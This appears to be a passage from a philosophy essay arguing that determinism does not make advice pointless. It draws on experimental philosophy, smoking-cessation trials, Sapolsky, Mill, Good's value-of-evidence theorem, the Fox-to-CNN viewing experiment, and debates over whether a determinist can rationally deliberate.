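To choose between the two accounts, Rose and Nichols gave everyone the Nichols and Knobe text, which also describes a "Universe B" where human decisions are outside the chain of causes. They asked some participants about A and the others about B. They recruited 66 people online and kept 60 after excluding those who failed a comprehension question or didn't finish. A computer search for the causal pattern that best fitted the answers supported their account, in which determinism leads people to deny freedom and that denial leads them to agree with the bypassing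 statements. The approach is reasonable, but the search method is reliable only with plenty of data, and 60 people is a small sample.

Their other evidence seems more convincing. If people simply confused determinism with fatalism, they should do so about everything, but they don't. Participants in another study agreed that in a deterministic universe a volcano still depends on the physical processes that lead up to it. Knobe found that people tended to reject the claim that programs and data have no effect on what computers do in such a universe, and he got a similar result for the effect of emotions on facial expressions. The problem seems to arise only with thought and action. The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) reports that researchers have often replicated the basic finding that people say actions in such a universe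 don't depend on beliefs and values. It recommends that they study this surprising response instead of rewording the questions until it goes away.

Neither explanation supports the pointlessness argument. If participants mean the bypassing statements literally, they are mistaken about determinism, because the man in Universe A ends up with French fries by deciding to have them. If they mean that such decisions aren't free, they haven't denied that advice could change those decisions. People who say that a computer's data matter in a deterministic universe have accepted the main reply as it applies to computers.

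Some scientific arguments support something closer to real bypassing, but they don't depend on determinism. *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing* (Björnsson and Pereboom, 2014) separates two routes to free-will scepticism. One uses work by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and the psychologist Daniel Wegner to argue that the kind of willing required for free will has no effect on what we do. The other, Pereboom's own, accepts that the will has effects and denies only that it gives people enough control to be free.

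Suppose Wegner is right, and something in the smoker's brain other than her conscious decision to quit keeps her out of the tobacconist's. Whatever it is, it works differently because of what the doctor told her. This would be a strange discovery about consciousness, but it would give the doctor no reason to stop advising patients.

### Advice, threats and tricks

Advice, blackmail and brainwashing all cause changes in a person's mind, and f and g describe a cigarette advertisement as well as they describe the doctor. These influences differ in which part of the person's state they change and how they change it.

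The doctor changed the smoker's belief about whether quitting would help by giving her a reason to. Suppose instead that her employer threatens to sack anyone who smells of smoke. Her beliefs about her health stay the same, but smoking now puts her job at risk, and she may quit for as long as she needs the job. This is coercion, but it still works through her mind, because it succeeds only if she believes the threat and wants to keep her job.

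Suppose instead that the doctor shows her a scan of somebody else's diseased lungs and says it is hers. She reasons soundly from what she sees, so the trick doesn't bypass her reasoning either, but it is manipulation. It would have worked just as well if her own lungs had been healthy. Honest advice depends on the facts, since the doctor wouldn't give it if the evidence were different, and the smoker can ask questions, look things up and reject it. Advice can also still work after the doctor explains how it is meant to work. A doctor can say "I'm telling you this because I want you to stop", but the trick would fail if the doctor said "I'm showing you someone else's scan because I want you to stop".

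Some cases are mixed. A photograph of a tumour on a cigarette packet conveys something true, but much of its effect may come from disgust. One way to find out would be to see whether the photograph still put people off if they somehow learned that the brand was harmless.

None of these distinctions requires anyone's choices to be uncaused, but they do affect how people judge each other. Murray and Lombrozo, in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, found that most people rate someone who acts under manipulation as having less free will and responsibility. Pereboom argues that people no more deserve praise or blame for actions with ordinary causes than for actions produced by manipulation. Even if he is right, there are other reasons to prefer advice to manipulation. The smoker who saw the wrong scan may go straight back to cigarettes when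 she finds out, and she will have less reason to believe the next doctor.

### What happens when doctors advise smokers

Doctors' advice to stop smoking is an unusually good test of whether advice changes behaviour, because researchers have repeatedly assigned it at random. Cochrane's *Does advice from doctors encourage people who smoke to quit* summarises 42 trials from 1972 to 2012 with more than 31,000 smokers. It is still the current version of the review, though its searches ended in early 2013. The reviewers looked at who was not smoking at least six months later, using the strictest measure each trial offered, and counted anyone the researchers had lost touch with as a smoker.

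In 17 trials that compared brief advice with no advice or usual care, the advised smokers were 1.66 times as likely to have quit (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.94). The absolute gain is small because only 2 or 3 smokers in 100 would quit without help, and the reviewers estimate that brief advice adds 1 to 3 more. If 2.5% would quit anyway, a ratio of 1.66 raises that to about 4.2%, so a doctor would need to advise about 60 smokers for one more to quit. Smokers given longer or repeated advice were 1.37 times as likely to quit as those given brief advice. Only one of the trials tracked deaths, and it found no statistically significant difference after 20 years.

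More recent figures for very short advice are lower. *Effectiveness of Very Brief Advice on Tobacco Cessation* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 trials of advice lasting three minutes or less, with 26,437 people. The ratio was 1.28, and it fell to 1.17 (1.07 to 1.27) after a correction for trials with disappointing results that had probably gone unpublished. These figures rely on smokers' own reports. In the six trials that checked with breath, saliva or urine tests, the ratio was 1.53, but the interval ran from 0.98 to 2.40, which includes no effect.

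Two of the trials show why the effect of brief advice is uncertain. In the largest, doctors in the Chinese province of Guangdong gave 7,015 smokers about 30 seconds of advice to quit, and 6,656 others the same amount of advice about fruit and vegetables. A year later, 8.0% of the first group and 6.9% of the second said they had stopped, but tests confirmed this for only 0.83% of each group. Smokers had to come back to be tested, so the rest weren't necessarily lying, but the trial didn't confirm any effect. In Hong Kong, nurses in emergency departments gave a minute of advice with a few follow-up phone calls, and after a year 7.0% of the advised smokers passed the tests, against 3.7% of the others.

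A wider overview of reviews, *Effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions among adults* (2024), estimates that doctors' advice of all lengths leads to 36 extra quitters per 1,000, and rates the certainty of that evidence as low. A doctor's advice probably helps a few smokers in every hundred at most, and half a minute of it may do very little.

The model implies that effects will be small. Most smokers have already heard that smoking is bad for them, so the message changes their state little, and of those it does affect, only the few who were already close to quitting will stop. If two extra people in a hundred quit, this could be the result of a completely deterministic process that has a decisive effect on those two and none on the other 98, rather than a weak or random influence on everybody.

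The trials can't settle whether determinism is true, but we don't need to know that to see whether advice works. If determinism is true, the nurses' advice in Hong Kong made a difference in a deterministic world. If brief advice turned out to be useless, the reason would be what smokers already know and how strong their cravings are, not determinism, and it would still be worth looking for a more useful message.

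### Sapolsky's sea slug

Sapolsky, who denies free will altogether, explains change in much the same way. He told the Los Angeles Times that change is always possible but comes from outside stimuli. His model is the sea slug, which can learn to pull back from an electric shock.

Neuroscientists understand this kind of learning in detail, largely because of Eric Kandel's work, for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 2000. A light touch on a sea slug's siphon, a small spout, makes it draw in its gill. After a shock to the tail, it reacts much more strongly to the same touch. The shock releases serotonin around the slug's sensory neurons, which makes them release more of their own chemical signal onto the neurons that move the gill. The effect of a single shock soon wears off, but after several shocks spaced out over time, the sensory neurons switch on genes and grow new connections, and the stronger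 reaction can last for weeks. In the terms used above, the shock is *x*, the strength of the connections is *s*, and the stronger reaction to a touch is the new action.

According to Sapolsky, events change people through the same biochemical pathways. He imagines a group of friends who see a film about an inspiring activist. The next day one of them applies to join the Peace Corps. Another, who admired the camerawork, signs up for a filmmaking course, and the rest wish they had seen a Marvel film. They arrived with different hormones, histories and attention spans, and none of them chose how the film would affect them. When Weiler suggested in *How to live in a world without free will* (2024) that people change because of their circumstances, Sapolsky added that change also depends on "who we are when we stumble into that circumstance". In the same interview he rejected the idea that without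 free will nothing can change and nobody should bother trying.

Sapolsky doesn't accept the argument that determinism makes advice, persuasion and behaviour change pointless. Fischer objects that on Sapolsky's account, as he reads it, people can be changed but can never change themselves. He asks why deliberation and the ability to respond to reasons can't play a part in a determined mind, and finds no answer in Sapolsky's book. Clark is far more sympathetic to Sapolsky, but he too notices passages that seem to deny people even everyday control, such as one where Sapolsky says that deciding to pick up a pen was completely out of the person's control. Clark thinks we control what we do but lack ultimate control, because we didn't create ourselves.

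Suppose the smoker decides to quit, throws out her ashtrays, asks her sister to phone every evening and stops going to the bar where she always smokes. These actions will make next week's influences on her different from last week's. In the model, her action at one moment becomes part of *x* at the next. The sea slug can't change itself this way, because it doesn't know that it is jumpy, has no wish to be calmer and can't arrange to avoid the laboratory. Earlier causes change both the slug and the smoker, but in her case one of those causes is a plan to change.

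Sapolsky would reply that she didn't choose to be someone who makes such plans. He says in the interview that you can't will yourself to have more willpower, and that by the age of three, a child's family circumstances have affected the part of the brain most involved in self-control. This is a good argument against giving her basic credit for quitting, but not against saying that she quit by her own efforts. A pianist didn't choose her hands, but she still plays the concert herself. And a person with little willpower can still keep cigarettes out of the house.

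The emphasis on outside stimuli also leaves out that people can change their minds without any new message, by working out what follows from things they already believe. Sapolsky says he lost his religious faith and his belief in free will in a single night in his early teens, as he lay awake struggling with questions he already had. Earlier events had no doubt prepared him for it, but the last step was thinking. Much good advice gets people to do this kind of thinking.

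### What the reply doesn't establish

On the interventionist account, there is good reason to think that the meaning of the doctor's words, and not just their sound, affects whether the smoker quits. Someone could doubt this whatever they think about free will, because "it's not too late" reaches her as a pattern of sound, and what changes is her brain. But if the doctor had put the same thing in a letter, or in another language the smoker knows, the physical events would have been very different and she would still have quit. If the doctor had said "it's now too late", the sounds would have been very similar and she would have gone on smoking. Her behaviour varies much more with the meaning than with the sound.

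Philosophers who think that only physical events cause anything will say this merely shows that meaning is a reliable guide to which physical events matter. That dispute about mind and body is unresolved, but it would be just as pressing if determinism were false. In practice, a doctor would choose the same words whichever side is right.

Someone might also insist that advice has a point only if the doctor could have kept quiet and the smoker could have ignored it, with everything up to that moment exactly the same. The reply doesn't show that either of them had this ability, but it is hard to see why advice would need it to have a point. A smoke alarm can't help going off when there is smoke, and it still serves a purpose. Unlike the alarm, the doctor knows the reason for the warning and speaks because of it. The reply leaves open whether a belief acquired this way can be rational, since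 f could describe a careful listener or a gullible one.

The reply also doesn't save everything that Diogenes wanted to protect. Hildebrandt imagines a daughter who decides to spend her life on the sofa, and suggests that her parents would prefer a philosophy that gives them a way to convince her that she is wasting it. Determinism allows for that, because she may listen. It is less clear whether her parents could also be right to reproach her, if a reproach means that she deserves to feel bad whether or not it gets her off the sofa. Compatibilists think they could be, while free-will sceptics think they should only give advice.

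## Choosing sources of information when the choice is itself determined

People often get advice because they went looking for it. A smoker who wonders whether quitting is still worthwhile might turn to the health service's website, or to an online forum whose members assure each other that the danger is exaggerated. Her choice will probably affect what she believes a few months later.

She can't choose the belief itself in the same way. If a millionaire offered you a large prize for sincerely believing, within the next minute, that Paris is in Germany, you would have no idea how to begin. The philosopher William Alston made this point in an influential 1988 article, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) describes the four kinds of control he distinguished. People have basic control over what they can do just by deciding to, such as imagining a pink elephant.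 They have immediate but non-basic control over things like opening a door, which also requires working hinges. You have this kind of control over your belief about the first word on page 3 of a book in your hand, because you can look. People have long-range control over things they can change through months of effort, such as their blood pressure. They have indirect influence over something when their actions affect it but they aren't aiming at a particular result or can't count on getting it. For example, someone who starts spending more time with relatives on the other side of politics may change their own views without intending to.

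Alston thought people hardly ever have long-range control over a particular belief. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a philosophy seminar, lists the methods he considered, which include looking only at evidence for one side, seeking out believers, avoiding nonbelievers and hypnotism. He thought these methods so rarely produce the intended belief that they give people influence over their beliefs but not control.

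According to the encyclopedia, philosophers widely accept that we can still influence our beliefs by changing what we read and watch, whom we spend time with and which evidence we attend to. They mostly disagree about whether we can control our beliefs directly. An honest inquirer needs only the indirect influence. To find out whether quitting at 60 does any good, the smoker needs a source whose answer depends on the facts, and she needs to be able to change her mind in response.

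### The regress

A determinist can object that the smoker's choice of source had causes too. She opens the health service's website because she trusts doctors, and she trusts doctors because her mother was a nurse. Perhaps a book she read at twenty also strengthened her trust, but her choice of that book had causes as well. Each choice depends on an earlier internal state, which earlier sources helped to produce, and the series ends with influences she had no part in choosing. So she seems to have no more control over what she will believe than over the colour of her eyes.

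This confuses the question of whether her choice of source affects what she comes to believe with the question of whether that choice ultimately originates with her or traces back entirely to things that were never up to her. The regress is a serious reason to think that it doesn't originate with her. But it can't show that her choice has no effects, because it relies on sources having effects. If what people hear and read made no difference to them, her mother's job couldn't explain why she trusts doctors. The comparison with eye colour fails because what she reads can change her beliefs but not her eyes.

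The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Aristotle met a version of the regress in his discussion of character. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he considers the excuses that some people are just careless, and that what seems good to a person depends on their character, which they didn't choose. Plato had said something similar in the *Timaeus*, where people become vicious through a poor constitution and a bad upbringing. Aristotle replies that people make their own characters by practice. They become unjust by cheating and dissolute by drinking, much as someone becomes a good carpenter by making cabinets. He admits that some people can no longer change, and compares them to a man who could once have listened to his doctors but ignored them, lived badly and made himself incurably ill.

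But the first drinking bouts had causes too. Some modern scholars suggest that Aristotle allowed for "fresh starts", gaps in the causal history of a character where a person begins something new. According to the encyclopedia, this probably doesn't help, because it is hard to see how a gap would give anyone more control over what they become. Its view is that Aristotle was unaware of the problem. He seems to have thought it enough that we can't explain how someone became who they are without mentioning what they did. That is a good reason to think that our choices shape us, but it doesn't show that we are their ultimate origin.

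### Mill and the Owenites

Followers of the social reformer Robert Owen, who held that a person's character is "formed for him, and not by him", put the regress to John Stuart Mill directly. In *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843, Mill agrees that if we knew someone's character and motives completely, we could predict their conduct as surely as any physical event. He denies that this leaves people unable to change. Circumstances form our characters, but our own desire to be different is "one of those circumstances", and by no means the weakest.

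He argues for this by comparing changing yourself with raising a child. Parents can't make a child brave simply by willing it, just as nobody can become braver or better informed that way. Parents have to place the child under certain influences, and adults can place themselves under new influences in the same way, provided their habits aren't too entrenched. Choosing what to read is one of the easiest ways to do this.

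Mill blames much of the confusion on the word "necessity". People without food will die whatever anyone does, and we call such a death necessary. Poison also causes death, but an antidote sometimes prevents it. Human actions are like the poisoning, because other causes can usually counteract any one motive. Mill suspects that determinists forget this too, and that most of them are fatalists "more or less, in their feelings". He thinks believers in free will have worked harder at improving themselves, though he attributes this to the determinists' confusion, not their doctrine.

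Mill then has the Owenite reply that we can change our characters "if we will", but that the will to change comes from circumstances we can't help. Mill answers "Most true", and thinks an Owenite who stops there can't be refuted. He says the wish to change usually comes from experiencing the painful results of the character one already has, or from a feeling of admiration that something happened to arouse. He insists only that being unable to change is different from being able to change but not doing so unless one wants to. He adds that believing change impossible can harm only people who want to change, by discouraging them, and they already have the desire that the Owenite says must come from outside.

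This seems right, but Mill is less convincing when he concludes that only a person of confirmed virtue is completely free. Smith (1980), in *The logic of J. S. Mill on freedom*, finds more than half a dozen kinds of freedom in the chapter, along with "a remarkably chaotic mixture of insight and confusion". That criticism doesn't affect Mill's point about self-formation, which is a claim about causes and doesn't depend on how we define freedom.

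### What a better source is worth

If the choice of a source has effects, we can ask how much a good choice is worth. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard answer in a 1967 note, which Torsell (2024) reconstructs in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good was responding to a puzzle from A. J. Ayer. Before a horse race, you can estimate a horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and many others. Each estimate may be correct relative to its evidence, so why prefer to base your bet on the better-informed one?

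Good's answer was that better-informed people can expect to make better decisions. Suppose the smoker has decided to quit and only one of two treatments, patches or tablets, will work for her. She has no idea which, so each has a probability of 0.5. Choosing the right one is worth 100 to her and the wrong one 0. If she picks without consulting anyone, her expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

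She could first ask a friend, who is right about such things 60% of the time. Following the friend's recommendation is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. Or she could ask a pharmacist, who is right 90% of the time, and following that recommendation is worth 90. The pharmacist's opinion is therefore worth 40 more than a guess and 30 more than the friend's, so it would make sense to pay a fee of 10 for it.

Good proved a general result. Someone with coherent preferences who can make an observation for free should never expect to do worse by making it before choosing. Without the observation, she has to settle on one act whatever the result would have been. With it, she can pick the best act for each result, and if one act is best every time, she can still pick that one. Let f(j, k) be the amount that act j contributes to the expected value through the cases where the result is k. Then

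Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. In the pharmacist example, choosing patches contributes 45 from the cases where the pharmacist recommends patches and 5 from those where the recommendation is tablets. Choosing tablets contributes 5 and 45 respectively. Taking the larger figure in each case gives 45 + 45 = 90, while choosing the same treatment in every case gives 45 + 5 = 50.

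The gain from consulting another source is zero if the same act would be best whatever the result. Suppose the pharmacist has already recommended patches, and the friend's mistakes are independent of the pharmacist's. If the friend recommends tablets, the odds are still 6 to 1 in favour of patches, and if the friend agrees with the pharmacist, the odds are higher. Patches are the better choice either way, so there is no point in also asking the friend.

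These calculations don't require the smoker's choice to be undetermined. They use the probabilities of the two treatments, the reliability of the sources and the values of the outcomes. Even if her upbringing made it certain that she would ask the pharmacist rather than the friend, the pharmacist would still be right 90% of the time. She will ask only one of them, though, and it is a separate question whether a determinist can treat both as options while deciding.

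The reasoning fails if she trusts the wrong source. Suppose that the forum's members are right only 40% of the time. Following them is worth 40, which is 10 less than guessing. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that she knows how reliable the source is. If she knew that the forum was wrong 60% of the time, she could do the opposite of what it recommended and get 60. But if she believes that it is right 90% of the time, she will follow it, expecting 90, and get 40.

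Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a forerunner of Good's argument in 1931, gave two arguments. The first shows that better-informed bettors actually do at least as well as others if their probabilities match how often things happen. The second, without that assumption, shows only that they expect to do at least as well, judging by their own probabilities. Someone choosing a newspaper usually has only the weaker guarantee, since newspapers don't publish figures for their accuracy.

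### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Researchers can test whether changing people's sources of information changes their beliefs. In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN. Picot interviewed them about the design in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN, and invited them to take paid surveys. Those willing to watch CNN for money chose up to seven prime-time hours when they were available. The researchers then randomly selected which households to offer $15 an hour for watching.

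Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the study had 763 participants, about 40% of them in the paid group. Participants were overwhelmingly strong conservatives, with an average age of 54, and watched an average of 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week. For nearly four weeks from the end of August, the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They averaged 12.4 out of 15 on quizzes about the programmes, which checked that they were paying attention. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction points out that the researchers didn't tell them to stop watching Fox.

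The paid viewers' beliefs changed. Yale Alumni Magazine gives some of the figures. They were 6 points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They rated Donald Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel towards someone. Their confidence that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad fell by a fifth of a standard deviation. They didn't think any better of CNN, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted that November.

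Most participants had a low opinion of CNN to start with, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that they believed anything they saw there. The participants got the offer through a random draw, so they were not the ultimate origin of their month of watching CNN, but their beliefs still changed. As in the trials of doctors' advice, the random draw makes it likely that the offer and the viewing it led to caused the difference between the groups.

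Everyone in the experiment had agreed in advance to watch another channel if the researchers paid them, so it doesn't show how people who would refuse might react. Moving towards CNN also didn't necessarily bring viewers closer to the truth, because Broockman and Kalla found that both channels tended to leave out news that was awkward for their own side. Fox gave little coverage to Trump's failures in the pandemic, and CNN was much less likely than Fox to cover the agreements he helped to arrange between Israel and several Arab states. These viewers probably benefited mainly from hearing things that Fox had left out, and a CNN viewer who watched Fox for a month might benefit similarly.

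Lempinen reports that two months after the experiment, most participants had stopped watching CNN and their opinions had returned almost completely to what they were before. Kalla is a little more cautious in Yale Alumni Magazine, calling the later data inconclusive but saying that many of the effects appear to have faded.

### How one source leads to the next

The payments changed what people watched for a month, but had much less effect on the tastes and loyalties that would decide what they watched afterwards. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". Some of this reluctance has little to do with politics. Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that a partisan channel's nonpolitical attractions can get people into the habit of watching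 it even though they don't fully share its slant.

Trust matters as well. Peterson and Kagalwala's *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* links surveys to records of Americans' web browsing and shows that people have hostile views of the other party's news outlets but rarely encounter them. Peterson and Kagalwala argue that these views rest on inaccurate stereotypes, so seeing more of the outlets can improve people's opinion of them. In the Fox experiment, watching several hours of CNN a week didn't improve participants' opinion of the channel, though by then they had heard Trump attack it for years.

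People also judge a new source by whether it agrees with the ones they already trust, and this can badly mislead them. Suppose the smoker judges other sources by how often they agree with the forum on a long list of questions, each with two possible answers, and that every source makes its mistakes independently. The pharmacist agrees with the forum when both are right (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06), so they agree 42% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures.

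| Source she is checking | How often it is right | Agrees with the forum | Agrees with the friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 90% | 42% | 58% |
| Another friend | 60% | 48% | 52% |
| Another forum | 40% | 52% | 48% |

If she starts from the forum, she ranks the three sources in reverse order. If she starts from the friend, who is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, she ranks them correctly. Her method is the same in both cases, so whether it leads her to better or worse sources depends on where she happens to start.

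She isn't trapped, because some evidence doesn't come from other people. If she buys the tablets that the forum recommended and still craves cigarettes, she has a reason to doubt the forum. This is much like Mill's idea that the wish to change comes from painful experience. Learning from experience works best when the results come quickly and to the person who made the choice, so it doesn't help people judge, for example, whether one country handled a pandemic better than another.

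### Luck and blame

In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy tries to explain why so many people hold beliefs that don't respond to widely available evidence. According to New Books Network's summary, he thinks people act rationally when they defer to peers and authorities in their social networks, and that bad beliefs are more likely when the environment they learn from is "polluted". He doesn't attribute these beliefs mainly to stupidity or laziness. His argument relies heavily on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good other evidence is, such as the fact that a speaker is an expert or that most experts agree. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, Levy holds that once we see how common this kind of evidence is, we can see that belief formation is largely rational.

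If Levy is right, a person with false beliefs about cigarettes may have reasoned just as well as a person with true ones, but had worse luck in whom they learned to trust. The smoker who started from the forum is a simple example.

A reviewer of Levy's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Levy sometimes seems to assume that trusting someone is enough to make deferring to them rational. In one of Levy's examples, liberals trust Anthony Fauci, the infectious-disease specialist who advised the US government during the pandemic, while conservatives trust Trump. The reviewer asks whether either group's trust is reasonable. That is a fair question, and we can often answer it by looking at the trusted person's qualifications, past predictions and what they stand to gain. But people have to learn from somewhere that these things matter, so being able to assess sources reduces the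 role of luck without removing it.

Levy concludes that we should manage the environment people learn from, and he argues that this respects their autonomy because it works by managing their evidence. His argument is convincing when the forum has to disclose that a tobacco company pays for it, since the smoker then knows something true and relevant. It is less convincing when officials hide the forum, because she can't judge it for herself, and the officials may have been unlucky in their own sources.

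Luck also makes it harder to blame people for what they believe. If the smoker can't believe at will, it seems unfair to blame her directly for thinking that cigarettes are fairly safe. Alston considered whether we can still blame someone for a belief if it results from something else they did wrong, such as refusing to look at the health service's website. But then we have to ask whether she is to blame for the refusal, which came from a distrust of doctors that she may have picked up as a child. Compatibilists can say that she still deserves blame if she was able to see that she had reason to check and ignored it. A free-will sceptic will say that she doesn't, at least in the basic sense.

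The two sides can still agree that she ought to have checked. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* notes that most theorists think a person can do something impermissible without being blameworthy for it.

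## Whether someone who believes in determinism can still weigh options

The smoker choosing between a pharmacist and a friend may be a determinist herself. If so, she believes the past has already settled which of them she will ask. But she also treats asking either one as something she might do, compares how reliable they are and prepares to choose. Some philosophers think she can't do this consistently, and that she contradicts her own beliefs every time she makes up her mind. Even if they are right, her choice still has effects, and the pharmacist's opinion is still more useful to her than the friend's.

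### The challenge

Richard Taylor held in *Action and Purpose* (1966) that people who deliberate must think that what they do is up to them, and that they can't think this if they believe earlier conditions beyond their control will determine their choice. Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that anyone deliberating between two acts shows by doing so that they believe each act is possible for them. He concluded that anyone who rejects free will faces "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency" (quoted in Kapitan's *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, 1986).

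The challenge applies only to deciding what to do, not to finding out what is true. The smoker can wonder whether quitting at 60 does any good while knowing only one answer can be true. But she can't sensibly wonder whether to ask the pharmacist or the friend if she knows the pharmacy has closed down.

Both sides agree that determinists make decisions. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, gives himself as an example. One morning he considered the weather and whom he might see when deciding what to wear, while believing that causes beyond his control determined the outcome. His opponents can reply that he was being inconsistent. People often are, so the example alone doesn't show that a determinist can deliberate without inconsistency.

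However, a determinist who weighs options is not obviously inconsistent. Kapitan points out that she believes earlier causes have already settled whatever she is going to do, but she doesn't believe they have settled that she will choose the pharmacist, or that she will choose the friend. Similarly, you can be sure that one lottery ticket will win without believing that it will be any particular ticket. So there is a contradiction only if deliberating requires the smoker to take for granted that each option is open, and not just to have no belief that any option is closed.

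### Two trips to the cinema

Simon-Pierre Chevarie-Cossette, in *Deliberation and the Possibility of Skepticism*, uses a pair of cases to test what deliberation requires. In Cinema 1, he wants to see either *The Fabelmans* or *Blade Runner* but knows that *Blade Runner* isn't showing. He can ask himself which film is better, or which he would see if both were on, but he can't rationally deliberate about which one to go and see.

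The simplest explanation is a principle called deliberative openness, which says that to deliberate about whether to do A or B, you must presume that each is available. Presuming is weaker than believing. Someone deciding which of two streets to take to work may take for granted that both are clear without having any opinion about whether either is blocked. If the principle is right, then whenever a determinist who thinks that only one option is ever available deliberates, she presumes something she denies.

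Deliberative epistemic openness is a weaker requirement. Your evidence must not strongly suggest that A is unavailable, and it must not strongly suggest that B is. This explains Cinema 1, where he knows that one film is off, but it lets the determinist deliberate because she doesn't know in advance which option the past has closed. Daniel Dennett and Kapitan have both defended principles of this kind. Kapitan imagines a hiker at a fork who says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that, "as far as I can tell", nothing will make him choose one of them. Kapitan takes the quoted phrase literally, so the hiker needs to presume only that his own beliefs don't imply that he will take the left path, or that he won't.

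In Cinema 2, Chevarie-Cossette knows that one of the films isn't showing but doesn't know which. He has no evidence against either film in particular, so epistemic openness allows him to deliberate about which to see. But deliberating would be as irrational as in Cinema 1. In a similar example from Van Inwagen, someone is in a room with two doors and knows that one is locked, but not which. Dana Nelkin remarks that this person can deliberate about which handle to try, but not about which door to open. A determinist who thinks that the past has closed all her options but one always seems to be in this person's position.

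Nelkin and Derk Pereboom reply with a third principle, deliberative efficacy. To deliberate about whether to do A or B, you must presume that you would do whichever one you decided on. In Cinema 2 this is false of one of the films, since he will see whichever is showing, whatever he decides. The smoker can presume that she would ask the pharmacist or the friend, whichever she decided on. The past has settled her decision, but whom she asks still depends on that decision, just as a meteorite killed the dinosaurs even though the big bang may have settled that they would die out.

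### A golf putt and a bowl of sweets

Chevarie-Cossette accepts that efficacy explains the cinema cases, but he thinks it is too strict a requirement in others. A golfer deciding whether to hole a putt from the left or from the right may well expect to miss. He therefore doesn't presume that he would hole it from the right if he decided to, but there is nothing wrong with his deliberation. The same goes for someone who is deciding whether to quit smoking and expects her willpower to give out.

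The principle is also too lenient. Imagine a man with a phobia of anything that makes him think of blood cells, who deliberates about whether to eat a small red sugar ball. It may be true that he would eat it if he decided to, but he knows he can't bring himself to decide to. He satisfies the principle, but his deliberation is still irrational.

| Case | Is it rational to deliberate? | Openness | Epistemic openness | Efficacy |
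|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema 1 | No | Rules it out | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| Cinema 2 | No | Rules it out | Allows it | Rules it out |
| Golf putt | Yes | Allows it | Allows it | Rules it out |
| Red sugar balls | No | Rules it out | Rules it out | Allows it |
| Determinist who thinks only one option is ever open | Disputed | Rules it out | Allows it | Allows it |

Openness is the only principle that gets all four undisputed cases right. A determinist might combine epistemic openness with efficacy, which together rule out the cinemas and the sugar balls. Chevarie-Cossette answers with a variation in which a mental block stops him from deciding on one of two things, and he doesn't know which. Deliberating in that case meets both conditions but still looks irrational.

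### The dilemma

In an older dispute about the word "can", G. E. Moore suggested that saying you can do something amounts to saying that you will do it if you choose to. If he was right, people could often have done otherwise even if determinism is true, because they would have done otherwise if they had chosen to. J. L. Austin objected that he might try to hole a short putt and miss, although he could have holed it. Keith Lehrer also objected, with the example of a man who has a pathological aversion to sugar balls. The man would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to touch them.

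Chevarie-Cossette turns this into a dilemma for anyone who denies that people can do otherwise. Deliberative efficacy replaces "I can do A" with "I would do A if I decided to". If some sentence of this kind captures what "can" means, people can often do otherwise, and this sort of scepticism about free will is false. If none does, the cases that show this also count against efficacy, and the sceptic is left with openness, which she can't accept. She could repair efficacy by requiring only that the golfer would hole the putt in several situations very like this one, but this doesn't help, because the same change would rescue Moore's account from Austin's objection.

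Compatibilists who think that people can do otherwise in a deterministic world can accept deliberative openness, presume that both options are available and believe in determinism without contradicting themselves. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, adds that their deliberation can be rational even if their compatibilism is false. The physician Galen was wrong about bloodletting, but it wasn't irrational of him to deliberate about whether to bleed a patient.

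So the challenge applies to anyone who believes that nobody can ever do otherwise, whatever their reason. Taylor and many later writers present it as a challenge to determinists as such. Many free-will sceptics believe that nobody can ever do otherwise. So do some compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible for what they do even if they never had an alternative.

### Pereboom's answer

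Pereboom's more careful version of efficacy, as Caruso sets it out, requires the deliberator to believe that if deliberation led her to judge A best, then under normal conditions she would do A on that basis, and likewise for B. Pereboom combines this with a version of epistemic openness, on which she must not be certain that she will do A or that she won't, and must not believe that doing A conflicts with anything she treats as settled.

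This version deals with the sugar balls, because the man with the phobia knows that he wouldn't eat one even if he judged it best. It also deals with the mental block. Chevarie-Cossette objects that people often decide without judging any option best, for example when two are equally good. He is right, but it looks like Pereboom could fill this gap. When options are tied, the deliberator can presume that if she tossed a coin, she would act on the result. Someone with a mental block about one of the options can't presume that.

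The golfer's case is harder. The phrase "under normal conditions" excludes cases where people forget what they decided or lose their nerve, but missing a hard putt is normal. Kapitan mentions that his principle needs probabilities when people aren't sure of succeeding. The golfer could then presume only that he is more likely to hole the putt from the right if he aims from the right. That is enough to make weighing the two shots worthwhile, just as a better chance of recovery was enough to make calling a doctor worthwhile for the patient.

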